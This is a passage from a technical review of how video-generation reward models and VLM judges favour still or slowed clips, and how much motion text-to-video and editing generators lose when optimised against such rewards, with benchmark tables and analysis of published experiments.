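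Accuracy on ordinary reward-model benchmarks is weak evidence of how a reward model responds to motion. The motion-quality head agrees fairly well with people on *VideoGen-RewardBench*, but the two clips in each pair there come from different generators and differ in many ways. In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) predicted which clip people preferred overall from the names of the two generators alone. They were right 77.4% of the time, compared with 73.2% for VideoReward. A reward model can therefore do well on such a benchmark by recognising which generator made a clip.

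### Tests on text-to-video clips

In *DenseDPO*, Wu, Kag and colleagues (2025) ran the simplest version of the test on text-to-video output. They sampled 10,000 five-second clips from their own generator, made a still copy of each by repeating one of its frames, and compared the copy with the original. They reran the test with frames 0, 24, 48 and 96 to check that the choice of frame didn't matter.

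VisionReward, a reward model that combines many yes-or-no judgements about a clip, rated the still copy higher in 68% to 71% of cases, compared with 18% to 20% for VideoReward. With 10,000 clips, sampling error is below one percentage point.

On Wu and colleagues' clips, VideoReward usually scored the moving version above a completely frozen copy, although about one clip in five would have scored higher as a still image. On edited clips, by contrast, its overall score was higher for the frozen copy 57% of the time.

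*IsoVRBench* is newer and covers more scorers. Li, He and colleagues generated 81-frame clips with Wan2.2-T2V-A14B, a strong open text-to-video generator, and made controlled alterations to each clip. One alteration, Frame Hold, keeps 8 to 12 frames and repeats each one until the next, so smooth motion becomes a series of jumps, with a new frame roughly every half second. They compared the scores of 1,000 original clips with those of their Frame Hold copies, using a scorer's motion-quality head where it had one.

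Li, He and colleagues report accuracy both with ties counted as errors and with ties excluded. The three shares below are calculated from those two figures and rounded to whole percentages. Ties include the few cases where a model returned no verdict.

| Scorer | Original higher | Tie | Held copy higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward, motion-quality head | 72% | 0% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 (VLM judge) | 65% | under 1% | 35% |
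| Qwen3-VL-8B (VLM judge) | 61% | under 1% | 39% |
| UnifiedReward-2.0-8B | 54% | 1% | 45% |
| PickScore | 54% | 0% | 46% |
| UnifiedReward-Flex-9B | 50% | 4% | 46% |
| VideoScore v1 | 40% | 18% | 42% |
| VideoScore2 | 36% | 34% | 30% |
| VideoScore v1.1 | 35% | 13% | 53% |
| VisionReward | 32% | 44% | 24% |
| LiFT | 9% | 79% | 12% |

Human raters chose the original in 93% of the pairs they saw, a much higher rate than any scorer's. But few scorers favour the held copy. VideoScore v1.1 is the clearest case, scoring the copy higher in about 60% of the pairs it didn't tie. It received 48 frames per clip, more than most of the others, so a shortage of frames doesn't explain its result.

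The amount of motion in a clip makes little difference to the scores from most of the other models. PickScore is a useful comparison because it scores single images, so it has no information about how one frame leads to the next. The two UnifiedReward models, which are built for video as well as images, did no better than PickScore on this test.

VisionReward gave the two clips the same score in 44% of pairs, and LiFT did so in 79%. Li, He and colleagues count these ties as errors in their main results, which makes both models look strongly biased against the original. Leaving ties out makes VisionReward appear to favour the original mildly, in 57% of the remaining pairs. In training, a tie means that the reward does not penalise the damage, so any other term in the reward can decide the outcome.

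The number of frames makes a large difference to some scorers. VideoReward, which normally received ten frames of each clip, chose the original about 58% of the time with four frames and 82% with 32. GPT-4.1 gained 19 points between four frames and its best setting, and Qwen3-VL-8B gained 16. But the average gain across all eleven scorers was only 4.4 points, so sampling more frames is not a general fix.

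### Why VideoReward's results disagree

The same motion-quality head scored the original higher than the hold-2 copy in 11% of edited clips, and higher than the Frame Hold copy in 72% of text-to-video clips. Neither result is likely to be due to chance. The studies used different tests and different kinds of clip, and these differences might explain the gap, but nobody has run both tests on both kinds of clip.

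One possible explanation is the source of the clips. The editing models in VE-Bench include older systems such as FateZero and Tune-A-Video, whose output may well flicker more than a clip from Wan2.2. Freezing a flickering clip removes the flicker along with the motion, so its motion-quality score could reasonably go up. Freezing a clean clip only removes good motion. This would also fit Wu and colleagues' result, since their clips came from a more recent generator.

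The other difference is the type of damage. Frame Hold produces long pauses and visible jumps, which are themselves faults of motion quality, so a scorer could penalise them without measuring how much a clip moves. VideoReward's motion-quality head also scored the original above the edited clip more often when the damage was a series of abrupt freezes. However, this can't explain why VideoReward did so much better on Wu and colleagues' frozen copies, which have no jumps. The type of clip seems a more likely explanation for that result, though Wu and colleagues tested the overall score, not the motion head separately.

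Nobody has yet tested a smoothly slowed copy of a good text-to-video clip. Such a copy is the nearest artificial match for what a generator would learn to produce, and among edited clips, smoothly slowed ones were among those that VideoReward's motion head got most wrong. Until somebody runs the test, the 98% capture rate is evidence only about edited video, and it would be a mistake to quote it as VideoReward's error rate on text-to-video output. There is direct evidence that VisionReward gives higher scores to frozen text-to-video clips and that VideoScore v1.1 gives higher scores to clips with held frames.

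### VLM judges

Li, Gao and colleagues ran their VLM judge, Claude Opus 4.8, on ladders built from a second set of edits, made with a model called UniVideo, so the scores are not directly comparable with the VE-Bench results. On the judge's scale of 1 to 7, the averages were:

| Version of the clip | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.29 |
| Hold-2 | 5.38 |
| Hold-4 | 5.29 |
| Frozen | 3.71 |

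The judge gave the frozen copy the lowest score on every source, with an average penalty of about a mark and a half. It scored the original and both hold copies about the same. Hold-2's lead of 0.09 is equivalent to one extra mark on about one clip in eleven, which is too small to count as a preference.

A judge like this, used as a reward, would discourage a generator from producing still images, but it might not lower its scores until the loss of motion was severe. The hold copies keep the overall distance moved, so it is an open question how the judge would score a clip with smooth, slower motion.

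Part of the problem is the coarse scale. When Li, He and colleagues asked Qwen3-VL-8B for a single digit from 0 to 9, it gave both clips the same digit in about half of the pairs, and GPT-4.1 did so in 17% to 20%. They reduced ties to below 1% by averaging all ten digits, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each. A judge that puts 60% on a 7 and 40% on an 8 then scores the clip 7.4 instead of 7. Even then, the two judges, given eight frames per clip, scored the original higher than the Frame Hold copy only 65% and 61% of the time. Both are older or smaller models than Claude Opus 4.8, so the figures may understate what a current judge can do.

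*NextMotionQA* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a similar split between large and subtle differences outside text-to-video. It compared VLM judges with experts on rendered 3D animations of human movement. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), was 0.70 on coarse criteria but only 0.10 when the judges assessed individual parts of the body.

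## Why would a reward model prefer less motion?

The clearest reason is that some rewards include a term for consistency between frames, which is largest when nothing changes. Rewards can also favour stillness because they score each frame as a separate picture, or because the people who supplied the training preferences tended to pick clean, slow clips. Some scorers also give nearly the same score to a mildly slowed clip, so they don't discourage the slowdown. Researchers have tested the consistency terms most directly, by removing them and scoring the same clips again. The evidence for the other explanations is weaker, and some of it is only correlational.

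### Consistency terms peak when nothing changes

A consistency term usually measures how similar neighbouring frames are. With $d_t$ again the unit-length DINO vector of frame $t$, the average similarity over $T$ frames is

$$C = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\langle d_t, d_{t+1}\rangle \;=\; 1 - \frac{1}{2(T-1)}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1}\lVert d_{t+1}-d_t\rVert^2 .$$

Any change between frames lowers $C$, whether it comes from flicker or from a person walking.

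Pixel-based terms also penalise motion. *Orbia* (2026), a benchmark of whether generated videos form a consistent 3D world, defines its flicker score as $100(1-\text{MAE}/255)$, where MAE is the mean absolute colour difference between neighbouring sampled frames. If a white ball covering 1% of a black frame moves to a new spot between samples, 2% of the pixels change by 255 and the score is 98. If the ball stays put, the score is 100. Huang and colleagues avoid this problem in VBench by measuring flicker only on prompts for static scenes, but a training reward also has to score prompts that ask for movement.

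Li, Gao and colleagues computed two such measures on their motion ladders of edited clips. Higher consistency and lower warping error count as better.

| Version of the clip | DINO consistency | Warping error |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.869 | 33.20 |
| Hold-2 | 0.919 | 23.39 |
| Hold-4 | 0.950 | 16.08 |
| Frozen | 1.000 | 0.03 |

Each measure on its own has a capture rate of 100%, as expected when a frozen copy always gets an essentially perfect score.

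The improvement for the hold copies is more surprising. If a clip's feature vector turns by a small constant angle $\varphi$ per frame, as it might in smooth motion, each pair of neighbouring frames falls short of perfect similarity by about $\varphi^2/2$. In the hold-2 copy, half of the pairs are identical, but the other half are $2\varphi$ apart and fall short by about $2\varphi^2$ each. The average shortfall doubles to $\varphi^2$, so hold-2 should score worse than the original.

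In the edited clips, the shortfall fell instead, from 0.131 to 0.081. If the measure averages over neighbouring frames as in the formula, frames two apart had a similarity of about 0.84, only slightly below the 0.87 for neighbours. Flicker would produce this pattern because it changes each frame independently and doesn't build up over time. The improvement for hold copies may therefore not carry over to clean clips from a recent generator.

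Freezing a clip or slowing it smoothly should raise the score either way. In the same example, slowing the motion to a fifth of its speed cuts the shortfall to $\varphi^2/50$. Li, Gao and colleagues found that their smoothly slowed copy had higher DINO consistency than the original in 97.5% of cases.

They then tested temporal consistency as one term in a composite reward, alongside a CLIP score for how well the edit follows the instruction and a DINOv2 score for how much of the source clip it preserves. Removing the temporal term cut the capture rate from 97% to 62% on the VE-Bench edits, and from 100% to 83% on edits made with UniVideo. Guessing would give 75%, so without the temporal term the composite picked the original somewhat more often than guessing on VE-Bench and slightly less often on UniVideo.

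Because the clips and the other terms stayed the same, this intervention shows that the temporal term caused most of the composite reward's preference. But it tested only one hand-built reward for video editing, so it can't show why a learned reward model has a similar preference.

A standard check against human ratings would not have exposed the problem, because on the unaltered edits the full composite had a rank correlation of 0.55 with those ratings, higher than VideoReward (0.46) or VideoScore (0.18).

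*TSD* (2026), a paper on generators that use only a few sampling steps, reports a similar result for text-to-video clips. Freezing each clip from a 14-billion-parameter generator at its first frame raised all four of VBench's frame-similarity scores.

### Geometry rewards can freeze a scene too

Some rewards check whether a clip shows a consistent 3D scene. They reconstruct the scene from the frames, render it again from the estimated camera positions, and compare the result with the clip. Ban and colleagues point out that a rigid reconstruction can't represent a running cat, so the cat's movement counts as error. A generator can reduce that error by keeping the cat still while the camera moves.

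*WorldAlign* (2026) leaves moving subjects out of the reconstruction so that their motion isn't penalised. But a generator can then reduce the error by holding the camera still, because a fixed viewpoint hardly tests whether the background is consistent in 3D. *WorldAlign* therefore adds a penalty for too little camera movement.

Ban and colleagues use a reconstruction that allows objects to move, but clips with less motion were still slightly easier to reconstruct, with a rank correlation of −0.27 between motion and reconstruction quality. Their reward also has a motion term, which multiplies scores for a natural amount of motion, smoothness and rigidity (neighbouring points moving together). Smoothness and rigidity are both highest when nothing moves.

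Three text-to-video generators were trained with and without the reward factor for the amount of motion. Removing it lowered a VLM judge's score for preserved motion from 0.83 to 0.41 on the Self-Forcing generator and from 0.77 to 0.40 on Causal-Forcing. On LongLive, which makes longer clips, the score hardly changed (0.71 to 0.70). Smoothness and rigidity terms can therefore suppress motion in training, but not in every generator.

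*SHIFT* (2026) describes the same problem with brightness constancy, the assumption behind classical optical flow. Training a generator to minimise violations of this assumption produced blurry, static videos.

### An image reward has no measure of motion

When developers apply an image reward to video, they usually score every frame and take the average:

$$R = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} f(x_t).$$

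$R$ is an average of per-frame scores, so shuffling the frames leaves it unchanged. An average can't exceed its largest value, so a still clip that repeats the highest-scoring frame scores at least as high as the original, and higher if the frames' scores differ. $R$ has no term rewarding motion that could offset this advantage.

This favours stillness more strongly when movement makes frames look worse. Suppose a ten-frame clip of a runner has six sharp frames that score 8 and four frames with blurred legs that score 6. The average is 7.2. If the runner moves more slowly and only one frame is blurred, the average is 7.8, and a still clip that repeats one sharp frame gets 8. Under the KL-regularised optimum described earlier, with $\beta = 0.2$, the ratio of still clips to fast runs is $e^{0.8/0.2} \approx 55$ times what it was in the reference model.

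A real camera blurs a fast runner because the runner moves while the shutter is open, so blur in a generated video may be correct. But in a single frame, that blur can look much like a badly generated leg. According to *Thinking with Frames* (2026), distortions in generated video tend to appear as blurry, fragmented regions caused by motion and inconsistency over time, while defects in generated images are sharper and better defined. A reward model that scores each frame separately can detect these video distortions well and still push a generator to avoid the movement that produces them.

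The penalty for blur depends on how the frame scores are averaged. Meituan's variant, which averages only the best-scoring 30% of frames, would give all three runner clips an 8. This removes the penalty in this example but gives no credit for running.

The effect may be small on a strong generator. In *TSD*, the frozen clips had nearly the same aesthetic and imaging quality as the moving originals. Both scores are measured frame by frame, so the moving frames were, on average, about as good as the first frame. An image reward would show little preference between such clips, much like PickScore in *IsoVRBench*.

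But a comparison averaged over many clips doesn't rule out an effect in training, where the generator can learn from small differences between clips for the same prompt. This may have happened when Meituan trained on HPSv3 alone.

In *Reward-Forcing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a generator based on Wan2.1-1.3B by back-propagating the score of ImageReward, another image scorer. The degree of motion was more than 10 percentage points lower when they scored randomly chosen frames than when they scored only the last frame. They attribute the loss to ImageReward, which assesses texture and agreement with the prompt but not movement.

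This intervention on text-to-video training supports the idea that image rewards suppress motion when they apply throughout a clip, but it doesn't show that blur is the reason. Pushing every frame towards the same ideal picture for a prompt could also make the frames more alike, even without blur. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the last frame works better because it comes at the end of the sequence the generator produces.

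### Clean clips tend to be slow clips

A reward model trained on human preferences can learn to prefer stillness even if nobody dislikes movement. In *McSc*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found a strong negative correlation between motion and visual quality in preference data for text-to-video clips, meaning that clips with less motion tended to be rated as looking better. They then trained a reward model on 121,100 annotated clips from five public datasets, and its scores also showed a strong negative correlation between motion and the other aspects of quality.

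The scorer may be correctly penalising errors, which current generators make more often when a lot is moving, or it may have learned to treat slowness itself as a sign of quality. The same two explanations could apply to the correlations that Liao and colleagues found.

Even a reward model that only penalises errors can reduce motion. Suppose half of a generator's clips for some prompt are fast and half are slow, and that 60% of the fast clips and 20% of the slow ones have a visible flaw. If training keeps only the flawless clips, 40% of the fast ones and 80% of the slow ones remain, so the share of fast clips drops from a half to a third.

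Under the ideal formula for the trained generator, the share of fast clips can't fall below a third, however strong the optimisation, because flawless fast clips score as well as flawless slow ones. Near-total stillness would require another cause, such as a scorer that rewards slowness itself or a generator that almost never makes a flawless fast clip. Real training can also reduce motion more than the formula predicts, for instance if the network learns to slow everything down more easily than it learns to fix limbs.

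Wu and colleagues describe how a preference for less motion enters human labels. When two clips for a prompt start from different random noise, one may be almost static but clean, while the other has the requested motion along with flicker or distorted limbs, and annotators often pick the clean one. To test this, they made pairs with similar motion by adding noise to a real video and denoising it twice. They then trained a generator with DPO on human labels for each kind of pair separately, using the same 30,000 prompts and about 10,000 usable pairs each. On a set of 419 prompts about human action, Dynamic Degree fell from 83.69 to 72.55 with the independent pairs, but only to 79.95 with the motion-matched pairs. The matched pairs also gave smaller gains in imaging quality (3.6 points against 4.9), so weaker training might explain part of the difference in Dynamic Degree, though probably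 not most of it. The experiment is good interventional evidence that unmatched preference pairs suppress motion.

That experiment used labels directly from people and involved no reward model. It supports the claim that a reward model trained on such labels would learn the bias, but it doesn't measure how much. Yang and colleagues' evidence on reward-model scores remains correlational.

### Some scorers barely register a mild slowdown

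A reward model can penalise a loss of motion only if the loss affects its internal representation of the clip. Li, Gao and colleagues examined whether this happens in their own reward model for video editing, before they added any motion input. The model is Qwen3-VL-32B, an open vision-language model, with additional outputs that they trained on human ratings of about 7,700 edits.

They used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict one piece of information from a network's features. They trained three probes on features from just before the final output, one each to distinguish original clips from frozen copies, hold-2 copies and hold-4 copies. In each run, they trained on all but one source video and tested on the one left out.

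| Original compared with | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 96.2% | 93.0–98.0% |
| Hold-2 | 52.9% | 46.6–59.1% |
| Hold-4 | 52.9% | 46.6–59.1% |

Guessing would give 50%. The average feature vectors of the original and frozen clips were also 13.83 apart, compared with 1.00 for the original and hold-2 clips.

The probe shows that a single linear rule can't detect the mild changes across different videos, but the information may still be there. A more flexible classifier, or one that compares each copy with its own original, might find it. Li, Gao and colleagues add that other training data or other ways of adapting the network might change the result. The hold copies keep the overall distance moved, so the probe provides little evidence about smooth slowing.

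The score also may not use information that is present in the features. Although the probe could easily identify frozen copies, the reward model scored the original above the frozen copy only 57% of the time. Fine-tuning on ladder pairs raised that to 73%, but the model still scored the original above hold-2 only 47% of the time.

With the differences between consecutive frames as an extra input, the model scored the original above hold-2 every time. Removing only this input from the finished model brought the rate back down to 47%. These tests used just 30 source videos, but a fall from 100% to 47% is far too large to be chance. So this reward model needed explicit information about changes between frames, at least with the training it received.

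Other video-language models have trouble with motion too. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (Du, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which Qwen3-VL answers a question about direction of movement the same way whether the clip plays forwards or backwards. The paper also introduces DyBench, a benchmark of 1,507 pairs of clips that show the same scene but need different answers, for instance because one clip is reversed or mirrored.

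| Model | Correct on single clips | Correct on original clips only | Correct on both clips in a pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 63.7% | 76.7% | 44.9% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 82.2% | 88.3% | 71.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.2% | 78.9% | 50.4% |

Accuracy is lower on pairs partly because both answers must be right. The gap between original and altered clips is more informative. GPT-5.1 was right on 77% of the originals but, if half of the clips are originals, on only about 51% of the altered ones. It seems to have relied partly on what usually happens in such a scene, so its accuracy dropped when the clip showed something else.

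All three models are behind the current frontier, and Gemini-3.1-Pro already did much better than the others. DyBench's questions also concern the direction and order of movement, not its amount. Its results make it more plausible that a scorer built on such a model misses a slowdown, but they are indirect evidence.

Insensitivity to motion doesn't by itself make a reward model prefer stillness, but if another term in the reward favours clean or consistent frames, nothing counteracts that term until the loss of motion is large enough to affect the score.

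### What could explain VideoReward's motion head?

None of these experiments directly explains the 98% capture rate of VideoReward's motion-quality head on edited clips. The reward has no hand-written consistency term, and it scores frames from the whole clip together rather than separately. The head also responds to mild changes, since it scored hold-2 above the original 89% of the time.

The reward model's training data are a plausible cause. Liu and colleagues' annotators compared clips from two different generators, so the clip with cleaner motion may often have been the slower one. The motion-quality head could then have learned to treat slowness as a sign of good motion, although the annotators judged motion quality separately from visual quality. Flicker in the edited clips, discussed earlier, is a competing explanation.

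Retraining the head on pairs with matched motion, then running the ladder on clean text-to-video clips, would help separate these explanations. The answer matters beyond editing because Choi and colleagues found that text-to-video training with VideoReward substantially reduced motion, even when the reward included the motion-quality head.

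## How much motion do generators lose when they are optimised against these rewards?

The losses range from a few percentage points to almost all motion. In the worst published text-to-video case, the share of clips that count as moving fell from 54% to 3% after training on VideoReward. In other experiments, Dynamic Degree fell by about 7 to 50 points. Most of these figures come from small open generators, especially Wan2.1-1.3B, so they may not apply to large commercial systems.

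### Nearly still video after training on VideoReward

In the clearest test, Choi and colleagues trained Wan2.1-1.3B with their velocity-matching method on three different rewards. In their standard set-up, each round uses 32 prompts, and the generator makes eight clips of about 3.5 seconds for each prompt. Training runs for about 90 rounds, with no penalty for moving away from the reference model. They used no classifier-free guidance (CFG) in training or testing, so the right baseline is the generator before reward training, also without CFG.

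The last two columns of the table show how much of the change in the Overall score (the Total described earlier) comes from Dynamic Degree and how much from the other 15 dimensions, calculated with VBench's weights.

| Reward used in training | Dynamic Degree | Moving clips, out of 72 | VBench Overall | Change due to Dynamic Degree | Change due to the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.17 | 39 | 76.02 | – | – |
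| VideoReward, all three heads | 2.78 | 2 | 71.04 | −3.2 | −1.8 |
| VideoReward, with HPSv3 in place of the visual-quality head | 5.56 | 4 | 80.39 | −3.0 | +7.4 |
| The same, plus an optical-flow reward | 75.00 | 54 | 84.13 | +1.3 | +6.8 |

With VideoReward as the only reward, the damage was visible in the Overall score, which fell by five points. With HPSv3 added, Overall rose by more than four points, even though 68 of the 72 clips didn't move enough to count as moving. The loss of motion lowered Overall by only three points, and gains on other measures outweighed it. Some of those gains may themselves come from stillness, which raises the consistency and flicker scores.

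This generator clearly improves on its own unguided starting point, but it compares less favourably with the guided version of the untrained model, which scores 83.10.

Some of the 70 and 68 clips below the threshold may still have had gentle motion. But 39 of the untrained generator's clips passed the same threshold on the same prompts, so the loss is very large either way.

Tests that only freeze existing clips can miss most of the risk of motion loss, because a frozen copy differs from its original only in motion, while training can change everything about a clip at once. On the text-to-video clips that Wu and colleagues froze, VideoReward scored the moving original higher about four times in five. But a slow clip with sharp frames and no distorted limbs can outscore a livelier one even if the reward model slightly penalises stillness. A generator can also lose Dynamic Degree without freezing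 anything.

### The optical-flow reward

To bring the motion back, Choi and colleagues added a term that measures movement directly. It takes eight pairs of neighbouring frames, spread evenly over the clip, and runs RAFT on each pair. If $m_k$ is the average flow of the fastest 5% of pixels in pair $k$, and $\tau$ is the threshold of 11.25 pixels given earlier, the reward is

$$R_{\text{flow}} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=1}^{8}\min\!\left(\frac{m_k}{\tau},\,1\right).$$

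A clip whose fastest pixels move 4.5 pixels in every pair scores 0.4, while clips at 12 and 20 pixels both score 1. Because clips below the threshold get partial credit, the term still favours the one that moves slightly more when all eight clips for a prompt are nearly still. A yes-or-no measure would rate them all the same. The cap removes any incentive to keep adding movement. In the full mixture, the flow term has a weight of 0.7, compared with 1.5 for VideoReward's text alignment, 1.0 for its motion quality and 0.1 for each of two HPSv3 scores.

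The resulting Dynamic Degree of 75.00 is good evidence that the generator can still make moving clips under this kind of training. It is weaker evidence that the clips got better, because the reward and the metric measure almost the same thing. The Overall score has the same problem. Adding the flow term to the HPSv3 mixture raised it by 3.7 points, but the increase in Dynamic Degree alone contributed 4.3 points, and the other 15 dimensions together lowered it by about half a point.

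A generator could in principle earn this reward by making the picture shake. That doesn't seem to have happened, since VBench's motion smoothness was 98.48 before training and 98.44 after. But a smooth camera pan would also earn the full reward, and neither number could be used to detect it.

VideoReward's motion-quality score rose in this run too, from 0.35 to 1.86, so the head does give moving clips high scores, at least when they come from a well-trained generator. Plausibly, slowing the motion is an easier way to raise the reward, and the generator learns to do so unless another term penalises it.

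A motion term didn't always prevent the loss. On SkyReels, the image-to-video generator, Choi and colleagues used a version of the flow reward that subtracts the median flow of each frame pair. This reward is highest at 5 pixels and zero below 3 or above 8. They trained SkyReels on the same mixture with their own method and two related ones, DiffusionNFT and RAM. Dynamic Degree fell from 64.63 to 47.56 with DiffusionNFT and to 51.22 with RAM, but rose with their own method. The scores are multiples of 1/246, which suggests 246 clips and a standard error of about 4.4 points for each difference. Both drops are much larger than that, and both generators' reward scores went up.

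Flow-GRPO's result on SkyReels was even lower, at 41.46. But its VideoReward and HPSv3 scores also fell, so the run looks like failed training rather than motion suppression.

### A loss that grows during training

The table for Wan2.1 gives only the beginning and end of each run. *CORE* (Su, Han and colleagues, 2026) followed the same generator through training against a different kind of reward, a latent reward model that scores the generator's noisy latents without decoding them into video. Su, Han and colleagues trained the reward model on pairs of preferred and rejected clips with a Bradley–Terry loss, froze it, and back-propagated its score through the generator's last denoising step. A second loss term trained the generator on real videos at the same time.

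| Training step | Mean reward | Dynamic Degree | Subject consistency | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 96.35 | 67.91 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 97.04 | 67.07 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 97.59 | 64.23 |

If Su and colleagues used VBench's usual 72 prompts with one clip each, 49 clips counted as moving at the start, 39 after 500 steps and 20 after 1,000. The decline was almost twice as fast in the second 500 steps. Subject consistency rose throughout, as expected when less is moving.

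The reward rose fairly little for this loss of motion. The scores are sigmoid outputs, so the rise from 0.636 to 0.742 equals about 0.5 on the underlying Bradley–Terry scale. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores predict that people would prefer a clip from step 1,000 over one from step 0 roughly 62% of the time.

Even before training, the reward model scored the small generator's output above real footage, which made the scores a poor guide to how far the generator should move. When Su and colleagues scored real and generated latents at the same noise level, the real ones averaged 0.55 and the untrained generator's averaged 0.67. By step 1,000, the averages were 0.54 and 0.78.

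However, their paper reports conflicting results for step 500. Another of its tables gives a Dynamic Degree of 67.06 and an imaging quality of 60.01 for the frozen reward at that step, and an appendix gives 68.1 and 60.0. Since 67.06 is not a multiple of 1/72, it is probably a misprint for 68.06, the untrained value. On these figures, motion hadn't changed by step 500 but image quality had dropped by eight points, whereas in the trajectory above, motion dropped by 14 points and image quality by less than one. A plot of the reward during training with the real-video term also shows no clear upward trend over 2,500 updates, which is hard to reconcile with a rise to 0.742. The figures may come from different runs.

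The drop by step 1,000 has better support. In a separate comparison, Su and colleagues built reward models on features from four different layers of the generator and counted the updates until Dynamic Degree fell below 30. This took 290, 420, 510 and 850 updates. The layer they chose for their method took 850, which is consistent with a Dynamic Degree of 27.78 at step 1,000.

Better agreement with human preferences didn't reliably delay the loss of motion. The reward model that lasted 850 updates was also the most accurate on held-out preference pairs, at 76.4%. But the one that lasted 290 updates was more accurate (71.6%) than the one that lasted 420 (68.2%).

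Without the real-video term, the reward reached about 0.95 within 20 updates, but the clips blurred by step 15, developed a grid pattern by step 24 and became incoherent by step 100. Generators can therefore exploit a reward like this in ways other than reducing motion. Stillness may be the failure that appears when training keeps individual frames looking reasonable.

Su and colleagues also tried updating the reward model on the generator's latest clips while training the generator towards a fixed high score. Dynamic Degree rose from 68.06 before training to 83.72 at step 350. At step 400 it was 70.83, still slightly above the untrained score, but by step 450 it had dropped to 16.67. With a lower learning rate, the fall took longer, from 89.67 at step 300 to 19.44 at step 750.

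### Training on ready-made preference pairs

VideoDPO is a version of DPO that gets its labels from an automatic score called OmniScore. Yang and colleagues compared VideoCrafter2, an older open text-to-video generator, with and without VideoDPO training. With training, Dynamic Degree fell from 42.50 to 32.64, while VBench Total rose from 80.44 to 81.93. The drop of almost ten points is close to the 11-point drop that Wu and colleagues measured after DPO on human labels with ordinary, unmatched pairs.

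Ordinary fine-tuning on preferred clips alone lowered Dynamic Degree by only 2.4 points, to 40.06. This suggests that much of the lost motion comes from training on the contrast between preferred and rejected clips. The comparison is imperfect, though, because Yang and colleagues chose those preferred clips with their own reward model instead of OmniScore.

Some of the VideoDPO figures don't fit together well. Motion smoothness fell from 97.73 to 92.18 and subject consistency from 96.85 to 95.69, although clips that move less usually score higher on both. VBench's Quality score still rose, from 82.20 to 83.07. That would require a combined gain of 31 points in the other four quality dimensions after VBench rescales the scores, which seems too large. The Dynamic Degree score before training is also a multiple of 1/360, as expected with five clips for each of 72 prompts, but the score after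 training isn't.

The most likely explanation is that the table combines results from different evaluations. A loss of about ten points is believable given Wu and colleagues' result, but this case is weaker evidence than the runs on Wan2.1.

### Less motion with the same weights

A generator can lose motion without any training. Pu and Kong (2026), in *NoisEasier*, left the weights alone and optimised the random noise behind each clip. They used T2V-Turbo, a fast text-to-video generator that needs only four sampling steps. At each step it predicts a finished clip and then mixes in fresh noise, so both the starting noise and the noise added later affect the result. Writing all of this noise as $\epsilon$, the generator as $G$ and the step size as $\eta$, each update is

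$$\epsilon \leftarrow \epsilon + \eta\,\nabla_{\epsilon}\, r\big(G(\epsilon,c),\,c\big).$$

Pu and Kong made 25 such updates for every clip and tested several rewards separately. ImageReward and HPSv2 (the predecessor of HPSv3) are image rewards, averaged over all frames. ViCLIP is a video version of CLIP that compares eight-frame sequences with the prompt. The motion reward uses optical flow, after subtracting each frame's average flow, and also favours flow that changes smoothly over time.

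| Reward | Dynamic Degree | Motion smoothness | Multiple objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.83 | 95.51 | 54.50 |
| HPSv2 | 54.72 | 95.19 | 64.66 |
| ImageReward | 61.11 | 95.36 | 73.78 |
| ViCLIP | 63.89 | 94.98 | 68.05 |
| Motion reward | 85.56 | 95.59 | 47.68 |

The multiple-objects score measures how often a clip contains both of the objects in its prompt. All three preference and text-matching rewards raised this score and reduced motion, while the motion reward lowered the score and increased motion. With the four rewards combined, Dynamic Degree was 71.39, about where it started.

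These values are consistent with 360 clips per row. On that basis, the losses are clearest under the two image rewards. If the clips are treated as independent, the 16-point drop under HPSv2 is about 4.5 standard errors, and the drop under ImageReward is just under three. The seven-point drop under ViCLIP is only about two standard errors, so its effect is less certain.

Because the weights never changed, the generator could still produce movement once the optimisation was turned off. After fine-tuning, the motion can be restored only if the developer has kept the old weights. The experiment also shows that little optimisation is needed to remove motion, since every clip started from new noise and lost its motion within 25 updates on average.

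### Rewards for consistency

Training for consistency alone has reduced motion in several text-to-video experiments, though the reported losses are often smaller or less precise. *Towards Subject Consistency over Dynamic Subject Sets in Video Generation* (2026) describes training Wan2.1-1.3B to keep the same people and objects in view. After 75 steps with a version of the reward that covered only local consistency, the model's dynamics score had fallen from 92.00 to 85.00, and its aesthetic and imaging quality had also fallen. The paper calls slowing the motion a "trivial solution" to the task.

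The seven-point difference might be chance, however. If the test used 100 clips, as the whole-number scores suggest, the standard error of the difference is about 4.5 points. The run was also short. Training against Su and colleagues' frozen reward took hundreds of steps to remove most of the motion, so a small loss at step 75 doesn't show how much motion would be lost with longer training.

*GeoFlow* (2026) uses a reward that combines a geometric score, which checks whether the background moves as a rigid scene should, with a DINO score, which checks whether each part of the picture keeps its appearance as it moves. Training on the DINO score alone substantially reduced Dynamic Degree but gave higher consistency scores than the full reward. Training on the geometric score alone largely preserved motion. According to the paper, this is because the geometric score puts little pressure on objects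 that move independently, whereas the DINO score applies to everything in the frame.

A geometric reward isn't always safe, though. The one in *WorldAlign* led to nearly static viewpoints when it was used alone.

### Optimising video editors

In their editing study, Li, Gao and colleagues used two optimisation methods to train against some of the same scorers they had tested on motion ladders.

Latent optimisation, like Pu and Kong's method, changes the noise behind a single clip, not the model's weights. Li, Gao and colleagues ran it in two phases. For the first 40 steps, they matched the clip's appearance to that of a reference edit. For the next 80, they optimised the composite reward but capped its appearance terms at the level already reached, so that only the temporal term could still improve. Motion fell by 55% in the second phase, from 0.044 to 0.020 on their measure.

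They also fine-tuned two generators with DRaFT-1. CLIP-T in the table is a CLIP score for how well the clip matches the text.

| Method and generator | Reward | Change in motion | Change in CLIP-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent optimisation, UniVideo | Composite | −55% | +0.11 |
| DRaFT-1, UniVideo | Composite | −61% | +0.05 |
| DRaFT-1, UniVideo | VideoScore, temporal consistency | −21% | +0.01 |
| DRaFT-1, UniVideo | RAFT flow | −35% | +0.05 |
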